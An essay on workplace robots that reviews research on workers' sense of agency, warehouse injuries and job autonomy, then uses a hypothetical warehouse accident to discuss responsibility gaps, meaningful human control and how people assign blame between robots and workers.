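Francesca Ciardo and colleagues studied a task shared with a physical robot in *Attribution of Intentional Agency towards Robots Reduces One's Own Sense of Agency* (2020). Volunteers had to stop an inflating balloon on a screen before it burst, but they lost points for stopping it. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes a small robot called Cozmo could also stop the balloon. They reported less control over the outcome when they shared the task with the robot. Sharing it with an air pump, which people don't see as an agent, did not have the same effect.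 This suggests that people's sense of control depends partly on whether they think the machine can act for itself.

Experiments like these can isolate the effect of automation because the researchers keep the rest of the task the same. They can't show how the feeling changes after months beside the same robot, when people know its quirks and their jobs may depend on keeping up. A bad outcome in these experiments means losing points in a game, which is very different from seeing a colleague get hurt.

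People can also feel more or less in control than they are. The operator in the invented warehouse accident could have felt in control because she had a button, while another worker may feel powerless next to a stop that would work. The experiments still give employers a reason to worry that people who share a task with a robot will wait for it to act first. Researchers would have to test whether this happens on a factory floor and whether it leads to accidents there.

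### Pace and injuries in Amazon's warehouses

A worker who can stop a robot may still have little control over her own job. The best-known evidence comes from Amazon, where wheeled robots in many warehouses carry shelves of goods to workers at fixed stations. The workers no longer walk long distances to find items, but the next shelf can arrive as soon as they finish with the last.

Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that these robots were associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones. The data came from more than 140 US warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. The keywords of the working-paper version (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2023) include "difference-in-differences-in-differences", a method that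 compares how an outcome changes in two groups and then compares that difference across a further contrast, such as busy and quiet periods. This should largely cancel out lasting differences between buildings, but the results can still mislead if something else changed at the robotic sites at the same time.

In the study described in George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), an injury counted as severe if it caused the employee to miss work, as broken bones and bad falls often do. Non-severe injuries were mostly sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems, and often led to lighter duties instead of time off. Under this definition, if robotic warehouses had more light work to offer injured employees, some sprains that would have counted as severe elsewhere would count as non-severe there.

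Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to the faster pace of work. The timing supports this explanation, since the increase was especially sharp around the winter holidays and Amazon's annual Prime Day sale, when order volumes rise steeply but the robots stay much the same. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People in robotic warehouses described the work as less exhausting, but some said they had to pick two to three times as many items as people in traditional ones. Citing an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2020) reported a bigger gap: about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones.

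Reveal said that weekly records from 2016 to 2019 showed an injury crisis at Amazon's warehouses that was especially acute at those with robots, according to a copy of its investigation in the AI Incident Database. Amazon disagrees that robots have made its warehouses more dangerous. It says that in 2022, recordable injuries and lost-time injuries were both less frequent at its robotic sites than at its other sites.

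These accounts cover different years and depend on how one adds up different kinds of injury. If a traditional warehouse had 50 severe and 50 non-severe injuries, the percentages in the study would imply about 30 severe and 89 non-severe injuries with robots, raising the total from 100 to about 119. If it had 70 severe and 30 non-severe injuries, the total would fall to about 95. The total falls only if severe injuries make up roughly two thirds or more of the original number. An employer could therefore truthfully report fewer injuries while many more workers were straining their wrists and backs.

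Pressure on Amazon's workers comes from company policy as well as from robots. The US Senate's HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, concluded that Amazon imposes speed and productivity requirements across its whole warehouse network. It also said the company's claim that workers have no quotas is false. If the committee is right, robots made it easier for Amazon to tighten requirements it already had.

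### Skill and discretion

A faster pace can't explain every loss of control. At Sigma, Kowalski found no significant difference in productivity standards or actual productivity among warehouses that used robots, conveyor belts or hand-pulled carts. Yet people in the robotic warehouses had less say over their work than people in the warehouses with carts.

In a survey conducted in 2022 and 2023, 1,506 hourly workers in 16 warehouses answered two questions about decision authority: whether their job let them make many decisions on their own, and whether they had a lot of say in what happened. On a scale from one to five, the average was 3.26 in warehouses with robots and 3.47 in those with carts. After adjustment for pay, length of service, department and other differences, decision authority was about 7 points lower in the robotic warehouses on a scale from 0 to 100. Workers there also reported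 less variety and learning, and those who used the robots directly reported less of each than colleagues in other roles.

These gaps are modest, and the study can't prove that the robots caused them, because Sigma did not assign robots to warehouses at random. Kowalski did, however, find little sign that it had picked sites with worse jobs. The job satisfaction results need more caution because the raw average was slightly higher with robots than with carts, at 6.94 against 6.84 out of 10, and robots come out worse only after statistical adjustment. The robots did not make the work feel much lighter. They do the hauling, but people still lift items off the shelves.

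Other workplaces have had better results. *Boundary Crossings* draws on interviews with owners, managers, engineers and production workers at three firms in Michigan. At a large carmaker, collaborative robots took over inspecting engines for oil leaks and faulty connections, a task people often got wrong because they were tired or bored. Skilled workers gained new responsibility for maintaining and controlling the robots. The researchers call this the displacement of tasks rather than workers.

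Workers gained more at Duo, where the production team learned to program the robots, and at Trio, which makes vehicle badges and has more than 20 robots. Most production supervisors at Trio could start the robots' programs, and many could diagnose faults. One operator said he had been promoted because of his interest in the robots. A technician who had never programmed a robot before taking the job could now build an automated system in weeks. Trio had been so short of staff that it bussed in temporary workers from 50 miles away, and its employees said nobody had lost a job to a robot.

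Trio's workers gained agency because they could start the robots, correct their errors and suggest new uses for them. The study describes Trio as a case of "agency expansion" partly because workers also gave the robots names such as Lucy and treated them as teammates, but naming a robot doesn't give anyone more control over it.

*Boundary Crossings* has an author who works for a distributor that sells these robots, and it does not compare the three firms with similar ones that had bad experiences. Several of the Trio employees it quotes were supervisors, engineers or technicians, who were more likely to have benefited than temporary staff. The study shows that robots can give some workers more agency, but not how often this happens.

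*Working with Robots and Eudaimonic Well-being at Work* (Schweizer, González-Romá and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger survey. Among 299 employees of a manufacturing company, those who worked more often with robots reported more autonomy in their jobs. The link was stronger among people with a positive attitude to robots. Schweizer and colleagues argue that robots take over routine tasks and leave people free for more complex ones. The company may also have given the robots to employees who already had more freedom, or such employees may have sought them out.

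Across Europe, the average effect looks negative. TechRadar's *Industrial robots make work less meaningful for real people* describes research by the University of Groningen and Colorado State University, which found that workers saw their jobs as less meaningful as their industries adopted more robots. The research used surveys from 20 countries and 14 industries between 2005 and 2021. An average over whole industries can easily hide firms like Trio, and it gives little information about which kind of robot people worked with.

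*Robots in the Workplace* (Smids, Nyholm and Berkers, 2020) offers a way to make sense of these mixed findings. It argues that robots can diminish or enhance each of five aspects of meaningful work: pursuing a purpose, social relationships, exercising and developing skills, self-esteem and recognition, and autonomy. A job can therefore get better in one respect and worse in another. An inspector at the carmaker might be glad to stop staring at engines for tiny drops of oil, but miss being relied on for a trained eye.

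We can't use the five aspects to weigh such gains against losses, and workers may well disagree about them. Some would give up variety for a job that doesn't hurt their back. Still, variety seems to matter a good deal. *Job well robotized*, a study of robots and well-being at work, found that job satisfaction and a sense of meaning were mostly associated with how diverse people found their tasks. Letting a robot take over the dull half of a job can improve the job, but not if the worker then spends all day on a single motion that the robot can't perform.

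### Is autonomy to blame?

At Sigma, workers in warehouses with conveyor belts, which move goods along a fixed path, reported about as little decision authority as those in warehouses with robots. A machine can therefore reduce people's say over their work without being autonomous. Controlling the flow of tasks, so that workers have to fit in around the machine, may be enough.

The design of the job matters as well. Sigma uses some robots that bring shelves to people at small workstations and others that travel through the warehouse with workers. Both kinds choose their own routes, but Kowalski found that people at the workstations reported less support from supervisors and colleagues, less job security and more physical strain than those who travelled with the robots. The difference in decision authority between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

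The loss of control most closely tied to autonomy is that people can't reliably predict how a robot will move, since a robot that chooses its own path can always choose a different one. Employers can reduce this problem with fixed lanes and lower speeds, but they give up some of the flexibility they paid for. Bainbridge's problem also comes with the technology, although it affects every kind of automation. Employers can't avoid it entirely, but they decide how many robots each person supervises and how often that person practises taking over.

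How much time people have to react depends more on a robot's speed and distance from them than on its autonomy, and a slow robot in a wide aisle leaves them time to act. Whether decisions are controlled from outside the workplace depends largely on what the employer buys and whom it trains, although even a firm like Duo would find it harder to keep control in-house with learned software.

The employer has the most choice over pace. Heinold and colleagues warn that if a company designs tasks around a robot's speed, the robot can set the worker's pace, which research links to emotional exhaustion and lower job satisfaction. But an employer whose robots can deliver a shelf every few seconds doesn't have to demand that rate from workers. Sigma's productivity standards show that a company can automate the walking without making the remaining workers go faster.

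## Can a robot cause harm for which nobody is responsible?

A robot can injure someone without any single person deserving the blame, and this may become more common as robots learn their movements instead of following a written program. In workplaces, someone is usually still responsible, contrary to what some philosophers conclude, because someone decided to run the robot near people and knew, or could have found out, that it would sometimes make mistakes. It can be very hard to say who that was and how much blame they deserve.

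### A dropped box

In a hypothetical warehouse, a humanoid robot works without barriers, lifting boxes onto high shelves while people pick goods from the lower ones. A learned policy controls its arms and hands. On Sunday night, the software supplier sends an update to all 500 robots of this model. They now hold boxes more gently, so fewer boxes collapse in their grip. In the supplier's tests, the new version drops one box in 100,000, compared with one in 50,000 before. If each robot lifts 1,000 boxes a day, the fleet should drop about five a day instead of ten.

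However, the gentler grip is worse at holding boxes wrapped in slippery plastic film, and the supplier did not test it on them. On Tuesday, the robot drops one of these boxes on a picker crouching at a lower shelf, and it breaks her collarbone. The box falls about a metre in less than half a second.

| Party | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | The fleet would still drop about five boxes a day, but not which ones | Tested more kinds of packaging, or updated a few robots first |
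| Manufacturer | The update had passed its collision tests, which did not cover falling loads | Added a test for falling loads before approving the update |
| Integrator | People would work below raised boxes, but nothing about the update | Programmed the robot not to lift a box above a person |
| Site manager | An update called "improved handling" was coming, and more stock now arrived in plastic film | Postponed the update, or tried it while the aisle was empty |
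| Operator | The robot had fumbled a box on Monday | Reported the fumble, or stopped the robot until someone had checked it |
| Picker | The robot had worked above her for months without dropping anything | Very little, since her job was to pick from that shelf |

The supplier knew that the grip had changed and the site manager knew that the packaging had changed, but neither knew both.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

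Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons. Put together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has enough control over a learning machine, or enough foresight, to be responsible for everything it does.
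3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore, a learning machine can cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

Matthias began with ordinary machines. A manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, and this gives the operator control over it. An operator who uses the machine accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

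Learning makes responsibility harder to assign. Programmers can test a neural network, but they can't read what it has learned line by line, because the network stores it as numerical weights. Some machines also keep learning by trial and error while they work, so they have to make some mistakes, and tests of an earlier version become a poor guide to their behavior. One of Matthias's examples is a robotic pet that learns to save battery power by galloping, then runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents may have had no reason to expect it.

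Sparrow imagined a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argued that neither the programmers, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly be blamed. He went further than Matthias by arguing that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.

That extra step does not fully apply to a warehouse, since an employer can run an ethical business even if some accidents are nobody's fault. But part of the reasoning behind it does apply. Sparrow thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what their reasons were, and an injured picker could reasonably ask for the same information.

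### Do people need control and foresight to be responsible?

Most people accept some version of this requirement. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We would not blame the technician, and society bears the loss.

Whether anyone is responsible depends largely on what a person has to foresee. The supplier could predict that about five boxes would fall somewhere every day, and the integrator knew that people would be working underneath, though nobody could have predicted that this box would fall on this picker on Tuesday. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it is no guarantee against a particular error. That seems too quick, because knowing that boxes will fall gives everyone a reason to keep people out from under them, even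 if the supplier can't know which ones will fall.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) makes a similar point with a simpler machine. Suppose someone chooses to use equipment they know is dangerous and that runs on a randomising algorithm. They can't predict or control what it does, but it would still make sense to hold them responsible for the harm. Nyholm concludes that unpredictability alone can't create a responsibility gap. The machine would also need to be an agent that acts independently in some significant sense.

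In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a way around the requirement. A person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility, agreeing in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous machine does. In the warehouse, the head of operations might accept this responsibility for the whole fleet. The picker would then have someone to question, and the head of operations would have a strong reason to ask about updates before they arrived.

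But agreeing to take the blame is different from deserving it. If the head of operations had taken every reasonable precaution, we might admire her for accepting responsibility and still think she had done nothing wrong. The proposal would also be easy to abuse. An employer could ask an operator to sign the same form, though the operator has much less power over the robot and may not feel free to refuse. This is presumably why the person's standing matters.

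### Did anyone have enough control over the robot?

The case for a responsibility gap is strongest when a machine keeps learning while it works. The humanoid in the example does not learn this way. Its policy stays the same between updates, so the supplier could have tested the same version that went to the warehouse, including on boxes wrapped in film. A person also released that version on a particular night and could have held it back.

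Sparrow compares programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The comparison fits a machine with its own aims better than it fits this humanoid. The robot works out how to hold a box, but people decide that it should lift boxes in that aisle, and they can change overnight how it lifts them.

Sparrow's discussion of commanding officers fits the warehouse better. He says that if a weapon's autonomy only means that people can't always predict what it will do, using it may be like firing long-range artillery. The officer accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place and is responsible if it does. Sparrow thinks this answer fails once weapons really choose their own targets, but he accepts that the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. The humanoid seems closer to artillery than to a weapon that decides to kill prisoners.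 If so, even Sparrow's argument leaves responsibility with the people who put the robot to work.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, apply this thought to companies. If a manager at a carmaker puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, we can fairly blame her when it hurts someone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less sure about blaming the developers, who have less power over the decision. In the warehouse, the site manager allowed a new policy to be used directly above people without first testing it in an empty aisle. He could have seen that this was risky without understanding neural networks.

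One difficulty with this reply is that taking a risk is wrong only if the risk is unreasonable, and the supplier had a good reason to release the update. Holding it back for more tests would have meant about five extra dropped boxes a day across the fleet, any of which could have hit someone. The supplier could have updated a few robots first, but the rest of the fleet would then have kept dropping boxes at the old rate for longer.

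The other difficulty is luck. Suppose that 40 other site managers installed the update just as carelessly and nobody got hurt. If carelessness is what deserves blame, they are all as blameworthy as the manager whose picker broke her collarbone. Nyholm describes a similar worry that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin raised about automated cars. They think singling out the unlucky users would be unfair, so they would make all users share responsibility through a tax or compulsory insurance. Such a scheme could compensate the picker, but she still wouldn't have anyone to blame for her injury in particular.

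It is therefore fair to blame people for carelessness even when they could not have predicted the accident. That leaves the case where everyone took reasonable care and the robot still hurt someone.

### Many hands

Philosophers and political scientists worried about a similar problem, known as the problem of many hands, long before robots could learn. In a large organisation, many people may each contribute a little to a bad outcome, and none of them may have done or known enough to deserve the blame.

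The dropped box is a good example. Nobody told the supplier about the plastic film or the site manager about the grip. An ordinary program with a badly chosen grip setting could have caused the same accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore reject the idea that learning machines created the gap in blame. They think AI adds to an old problem by bringing more parties into each decision and making the machine's behaviour harder to explain.

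Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that armies can deal with this through the chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among people at different levels. A warehouse has a chain of command too, but it covers only the company's own staff. The site manager can't give orders to the supplier's engineers, who may not even know who he is. Contracts could partly make up for this, for instance by requiring the warehouse to report new packaging and the supplier to report changes in grip. If nobody thought to write such a contract, someone may be to blame for that, even though no individual had both pieces of information.

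### Could the robot be to blame?

Sparrow argues that holding a machine morally responsible makes sense only if we could punish it. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would not be punishment, in his view, unless the robot suffered in a way that mattered morally. And if it could suffer like that, we would have to worry about its welfare as we do about a person's, which would defeat the purpose of sending it to war in place of soldiers.

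Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Child soldiers can make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't fully control them, but the children don't understand enough to bear full moral responsibility. He thinks robots could stay in this position for a long time.

Not everyone accepts that responsibility depends on punishment, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* examines whether a robot could be a suitable target for punishment. Nyholm's account of responsibility gives a simpler reason not to blame the humanoid. He points out that a responsible agent can understand criticism and then defend its actions or change them, and neither an automated car nor a robot that lifts boxes can do this. The supplier can retrain the humanoid to grip film-wrapped boxes properly, but that would be a repair rather than the robot responding to criticism.

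Stedtler and Leventi (2025) report in *Who is responsible?* that people sometimes blame robots, especially ones that seem autonomous. That doesn't show that the robots deserve blame. Making a robot a legal person wouldn't show it either, because that is a proposal about who pays.

### Robots under supervision

Nyholm thinks the debate goes wrong by treating robots as if they act alone. He accepts that an automated car is a limited kind of agent, since it pursues goals, responds to its surroundings and follows rules. But people give it those goals, watch how it performs and can stop or alter it. He therefore sees its actions as part of a collaboration in which people are in charge.

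He imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult had the idea and supervises. We would hold the adult responsible. He argues that people are likewise responsible for a robot's actions when they initiate and manage the collaboration, and that the difficult question is which of them is most responsible.

Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start, stop or take over from it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands at least roughly how it works. Ownership and people's roles also matter. In the warehouse, the operator can stop the robot and is best placed to see it fumble. The supplier understands its grip better than anyone on site. The site manager decides where it works and whether to accept updates. These answers at least rule out the picker and give an investigator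 a starting point.

Pointing to human supervision is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a robot's autonomy removes everyone else's responsibility. The reply is less convincing when the supervisors have little control in practice. If a robot drops a box, for example, the operator can stop the robot but cannot stop the box from falling. The supplier can correct the robot's grip after the accident, but this gives it control only over later boxes.

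The bank robbery is also an easier case because the adult wanted the bank robbed. Nobody in the warehouse wanted the box to fall, so even if the robot was working towards their goals, they may not be to blame for the injury. We still need to know whether they took enough care. Nyholm accepts that real gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of advanced robots. He also leaves open who is most responsible when one party sets a machine's task and a separate company monitors and updates it, which is the usual arrangement with a rented warehouse robot.

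### Is the gap new, and does it matter?

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that philosophers still disagree about whether responsibility gaps are possible. Among the sceptics, Daniel Tigard argues that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new machines. Peter Königs questions when a gap is supposed to occur and why it would be so bad.

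Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that a robot can cause harm for which nobody is to blame, but they do not find this troubling. Bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took reasonable precautions, and we don't insist on finding a culprit. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for robots, provided that the technology reduces the overall risk and keeps the risk to each individual as low as is technically feasible.

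The second condition matters in the warehouse. The update halved the number of dropped boxes across the fleet, but it increased the risk to anyone who worked below boxes wrapped in film. A picker at that site could fairly complain that the update had made other people safer by putting her in more danger, especially if a few more tests would have prevented the added risk.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but object that Simpson and Müller assume an answer to the hardest question, what counts as reasonable care. Engineers have long experience of what a safe bridge requires, but nobody has comparable standards for a system whose behaviour depends on its training data and on several companies. They also object to leaving the decision to engineers, who may honestly believe that they did everything anyone could expect. Courts judging medical negligence used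 to rely heavily on doctors' own opinions, but have become less willing to because professional opinion can be too conservative or self-interested. Similarly, the supplier may consider one dropped box in 100,000 excellent, but the pickers who have to work underneath might want a say in whether that is good enough.

### Four gaps and the wish to punish

Much of this debate is about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that responsibility includes several other things that can also be lacking, and they distinguish four responsibility gaps.

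Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with the culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. This gap matters partly because people who can always find an excuse have less reason to be careful.

A moral accountability gap opens when people can't explain to one another what happened and why they acted as they did. The picker might ask the operator why the robot dropped the box, but the operator doesn't know. The supplier's engineers may be able to show that the film slipped, but not why the policy produced such a loose grip. They may also refuse to discuss the details because they are trade secrets. This gap can exist even when it is obvious who is to blame. If nobody is to blame, a full and honest explanation to the picker can still close it.

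A public accountability gap concerns officials and public bodies, which owe citizens explanations. A private warehouse has no such gap of its own, but if a safety inspectorate had approved the robot based on tests that only the supplier could understand, the inspectors could not justify their approval to the public.

An active responsibility gap exists before anyone gets hurt. It arises when people don't recognise that preventing harm is part of their job, or when they recognise it but lack the ability or motivation to act. The site manager may believe that checking updates is the supplier's job. The operator may know that she should report a fumbled box, but also that reporting it will stop the line and annoy her supervisor. Of the four gaps, this is probably the most useful for an employer to look for, because its signs are visible even when every box reaches its shelf.

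Danaher, whose work Nyholm discusses, describes a further problem, the retribution gap. When an agent injures someone, people generally want to see an individual punished. If the agent is a robot and no human is fully responsible, that wish has no proper target. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, treats Sparrow's argument as the classic statement of the underlying difficulty. Even if the picker is compensated, her colleagues may still want to see someone lose their job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci pass on Danaher's warning that this can encourage people to look for a scapegoat. The operator, who saw the robot fumble on Monday and kept it running, would be an obvious candidate. Because a strong wish to punish is not evidence that anyone deserves punishment, a retribution gap is a reason to be more careful about blame.

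### Meaningful human control

A company could design the robot and the work around it so that someone is clearly responsible before any accident happens. This is the idea behind meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments used it without agreeing on what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it precisely enough for engineers to apply it to robots and cars as well as weapons.

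They argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process, but may have no information or alternatives. Even a person whose actions affect the outcome may misunderstand what the machine can do, or be unable to respond well under the circumstances. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that operators tend to accept whatever an automated system proposes.

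The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued, roughly, that people are responsible for an action only if the process behind it can respond to reasons and is really their own. A man acting under the influence of a drug that someone slipped into his drink fails this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these two requirements into conditions for machines, which they call tracking and tracing.

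The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. "System" means the robot together with the people and procedures around it. The robot itself doesn't have to understand why injuring people is bad, as long as the system as a whole responds to that reason.

The robot in the example did not meet the tracking requirement. It took account of where the shelf was and how easily the box would crush, but it lifted the box the same way whether or not someone was crouching below. The integrator could have fixed this by making the robot wait until the space underneath was clear. A rule that pickers and the robot use the aisle at different times would also have worked, without a software change. Tracking also requires a response to changing facts, so the warehouse needed some way to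 tell the supplier about the plastic film.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who both understands what it can and can't do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that this person must be capable of fulfilling that role. The supplier's engineers understood the policy, but they thought of a dropped box as damaged stock. The site manager cared about his pickers' safety but didn't know what the update changed, so neither he nor the engineers met the condition.

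To meet the tracing condition, the warehouse could train a safety engineer to understand the robot's test results and give her the authority and time to refuse an update. Writing the operator's name on a form would not help. Kozlovski likewise argues that simply declaring the safety driver responsible for the 2018 Uber crash would not have met the condition. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the same crash to show that responsibility can extend well beyond the person at the wheel. Uber chose to test an unfinished system on public roads, and Arizona's authorities allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies.

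The claim that nobody has enough control or foresight would be false in a workplace that met both conditions. Meeting them might also help with the other gaps, because a person who understands the robot can explain an accident and is more likely to notice a danger beforehand.

### Can anyone measure it?

Both conditions are hard to check. Tracking refers to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, but those reasons conflict. The employer wants boxes on shelves quickly, customers want them undamaged, and pickers want nothing heavy moving above their heads. The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count or how much, so someone has to decide.

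Kozlovski raises a deeper problem, which is that the relevant reasons may not favour a single action even after we have identified and weighed them all. Suppose one grip setting would crush more boxes and another would make the robot slower, so that pickers had to spend longer near it. Reasonable people might find neither setting better overall. If the robot uses one of them, it is hard to say whether it has responded correctly to our reasons or the supplier has simply chosen for us.

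Tracing has a similar weakness because it depends on what it means to "understand" a system. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how the system typically behaves, or whether a person needs expert knowledge of its inner workings. The framework deliberately leaves this open so that people can adapt it to different settings. That is sensible in theory, but it lets an employer claim that an hour's training has given an operator all the understanding she needs.

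Later work has tried to make the conditions easier to apply. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree. A system does better the more closely its behaviour follows the reasons and intentions of the people meant to control it, including when those change. A company can therefore compare two designs without defining exactly where meaningful control begins.

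Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest two practical steps. The first is to map everyone involved in designing, running and regulating a system, and what each wants from it. The second is to examine what these people can do and check that the system doesn't require more. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had already begun such a map for cars that switch between human and automated driving, and Kozlovski lists applications of the framework to surgical robots, diagnostic software and military drones. These examples show that people can use the framework to analyse a system, but to test whether it prevents harm, researchers would have to compare accidents at sites that follow it with those at similar sites that don't.

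A warehouse could still run simple checks itself. It could test tracking by putting a dummy below the shelf, varying the packaging and counting how often the robot lifts a box anyway. It could test tracing by asking the safety engineer to predict how the robot will handle unfamiliar loads, then comparing her predictions with what the robot does. If she were usually wrong, the employer would learn before an accident that nobody on site understood the robot well enough to answer for it.

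## Whom do people blame when a robot and a worker are both involved?

In experiments, people usually blame a robot more if they believe it acts autonomously, but they rarely clear the human of all blame. Unlike a robot, the worker closest to the machine can lose her job or end up in court after a real accident, so she may take the blame for decisions that other people made.

### When people blame the robot

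In *Attributing Blame to Robots*, Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan had 164 people read about teams of humans and robots failing at a task. The 18 scenarios came from healthcare, the military and industry, according to Wells in *Humans don't love work robots, and that could create a productivity paradox*. Participants divided the blame among the human, the robot and environmental factors. They blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as the human, but gave a non-autonomous robot almost as little blame as the environment.

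Publicity for the study made this finding sound stronger. According to the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous*, participants usually blamed the robot when the human was only monitoring it, but according to the study's abstract, humans received the most blame in general. Some of the "accidents" also caused no injuries. In one scenario, a warehouse robot brings the wrong parts and a shipment leaves late. Wells says the robot was clearly to blame, although somebody had loaded it incorrectly.

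In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2024) used scenarios in which someone got hurt. In one, a worker is repairing a conveyor belt at a car plant when a metal rod pierces their shoulder. Some participants read that an "autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod, while others read the same text with "fabrication machine" instead. In two studies with 145 and 143 participants, people blamed the robots more than the machines, but only by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. They also thought the robots had more capacity for things like self-control, which seems to explain part of the difference in blame.

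The first of these studies also asked about a manager responsible for employees' safety, and people blamed the manager about equally in both versions. This is some reassurance for anyone who worries that employers could shift blame onto their robots. The study did not ask how much people blamed the injured worker.

People who work with a robot themselves may shift blame from the team to the robot. Kim and Hinds (2006), in *Who Should I Blame?*, observed a delivery robot in a hospital, then ran an experiment that varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave the more autonomous robot more credit and more blame, and gave less of both to themselves and the other participants. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less, but they didn't blame the robot less. Explanations reduced blame more when the robot was more autonomous.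 In a warehouse, a packer who knows that a robot stopped because of a dirty sensor has less reason to suspect a colleague.

### When people blame the human

Other experiments have found that people blame the machine less. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), participants judged a person, a group of people or a robot in cases that did or did not end in harm. When there was harm, they blamed the robot less than the humans. They also blamed the robot less when its actions caused harm than when they didn't, though this difference was barely statistically significant in one comparison and not significant in the other. People tend to blame humans more when the outcome is worse. If that pattern holds at work, a study of late shipments could understate how much people would blame the operator after a serious injury.

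*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) studied cars in which a human and a machine share control. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed a machine as much as a human. When both made a mistake, one by driving wrongly and the other by failing to step in, people blamed the machine less than the human.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which a bank's lending team makes a harmful mistake and no one knows which member caused it. The studies test the common assumption that people will blame a machine whenever they can, although the AI was office software, not a robot. In the fourth study, with 601 participants, people gave a human employee about 64 points of responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI, and 55 when it was another human. Participants who imagined being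 the employee gave themselves 56 points with an AI teammate and 45 with a human one.

Much of this disagreement comes from what each study compared. Furlough's team compared autonomous robots with less autonomous machines, as did Dawtry and Callan, and the autonomous robots got more blame. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a human, and the AI got less blame, apparently because participants thought it had less autonomy. Both results fit the idea that blame rises with perceived autonomy, if people see robots as more autonomous than ordinary machines but less autonomous than humans. However, Stedtler and Leventi cite an experiment in which participants held a partner more responsible when it seemed to have less agency, so perceived autonomy can't explain every result.

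### Feeling responsible

Software that helps a person supervise a robot can change how responsible that person feels. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions in each emergency, but support software let participants choose from all six, four, two or one of them, depending on their group. They had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

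People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt that they had understood less and had less effect on the outcome. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference. The paper is inconsistent about whether people with one option shifted responsibility to the AI, since the abstract reports no change and the results section reports a significant one.

The group with one option made the best decisions, because in the first nine emergencies the software left only the correct action. With two or more options, the software did not measurably improve decisions. Only the one-option version made the drone safer, and it also left people feeling least responsible. People in that group could still reject the single option, but did so in only about 3 per cent of decisions, presumably because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. A remote supervisor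 whose screen offers only a "restart" button is in a similar position, and her employer may still hold her responsible for pressing it.

Stedtler and Leventi raise the concern that blame may also depend on who the worker is. Designers often give robots a gender, and people may apply their expectations of men and women when a robot makes a mistake. If a hospital robot with a woman's voice gets something wrong, for example, patients might expect a female nurse to apologise and fix the problem, and blame her if she doesn't. This argument is philosophical, not experimental. Researchers could test it by describing the same robot error to different people and changing only the gender of the worker nearby.

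### What written scenarios can't show

Readers of a scenario learn how autonomous the robot was, but after a real accident, workers may have to rely on the company's word for that, and their opinions may change as more facts come out. Blaming someone in a questionnaire also carries no risk, whereas an employee who blames her manager might lose her job.

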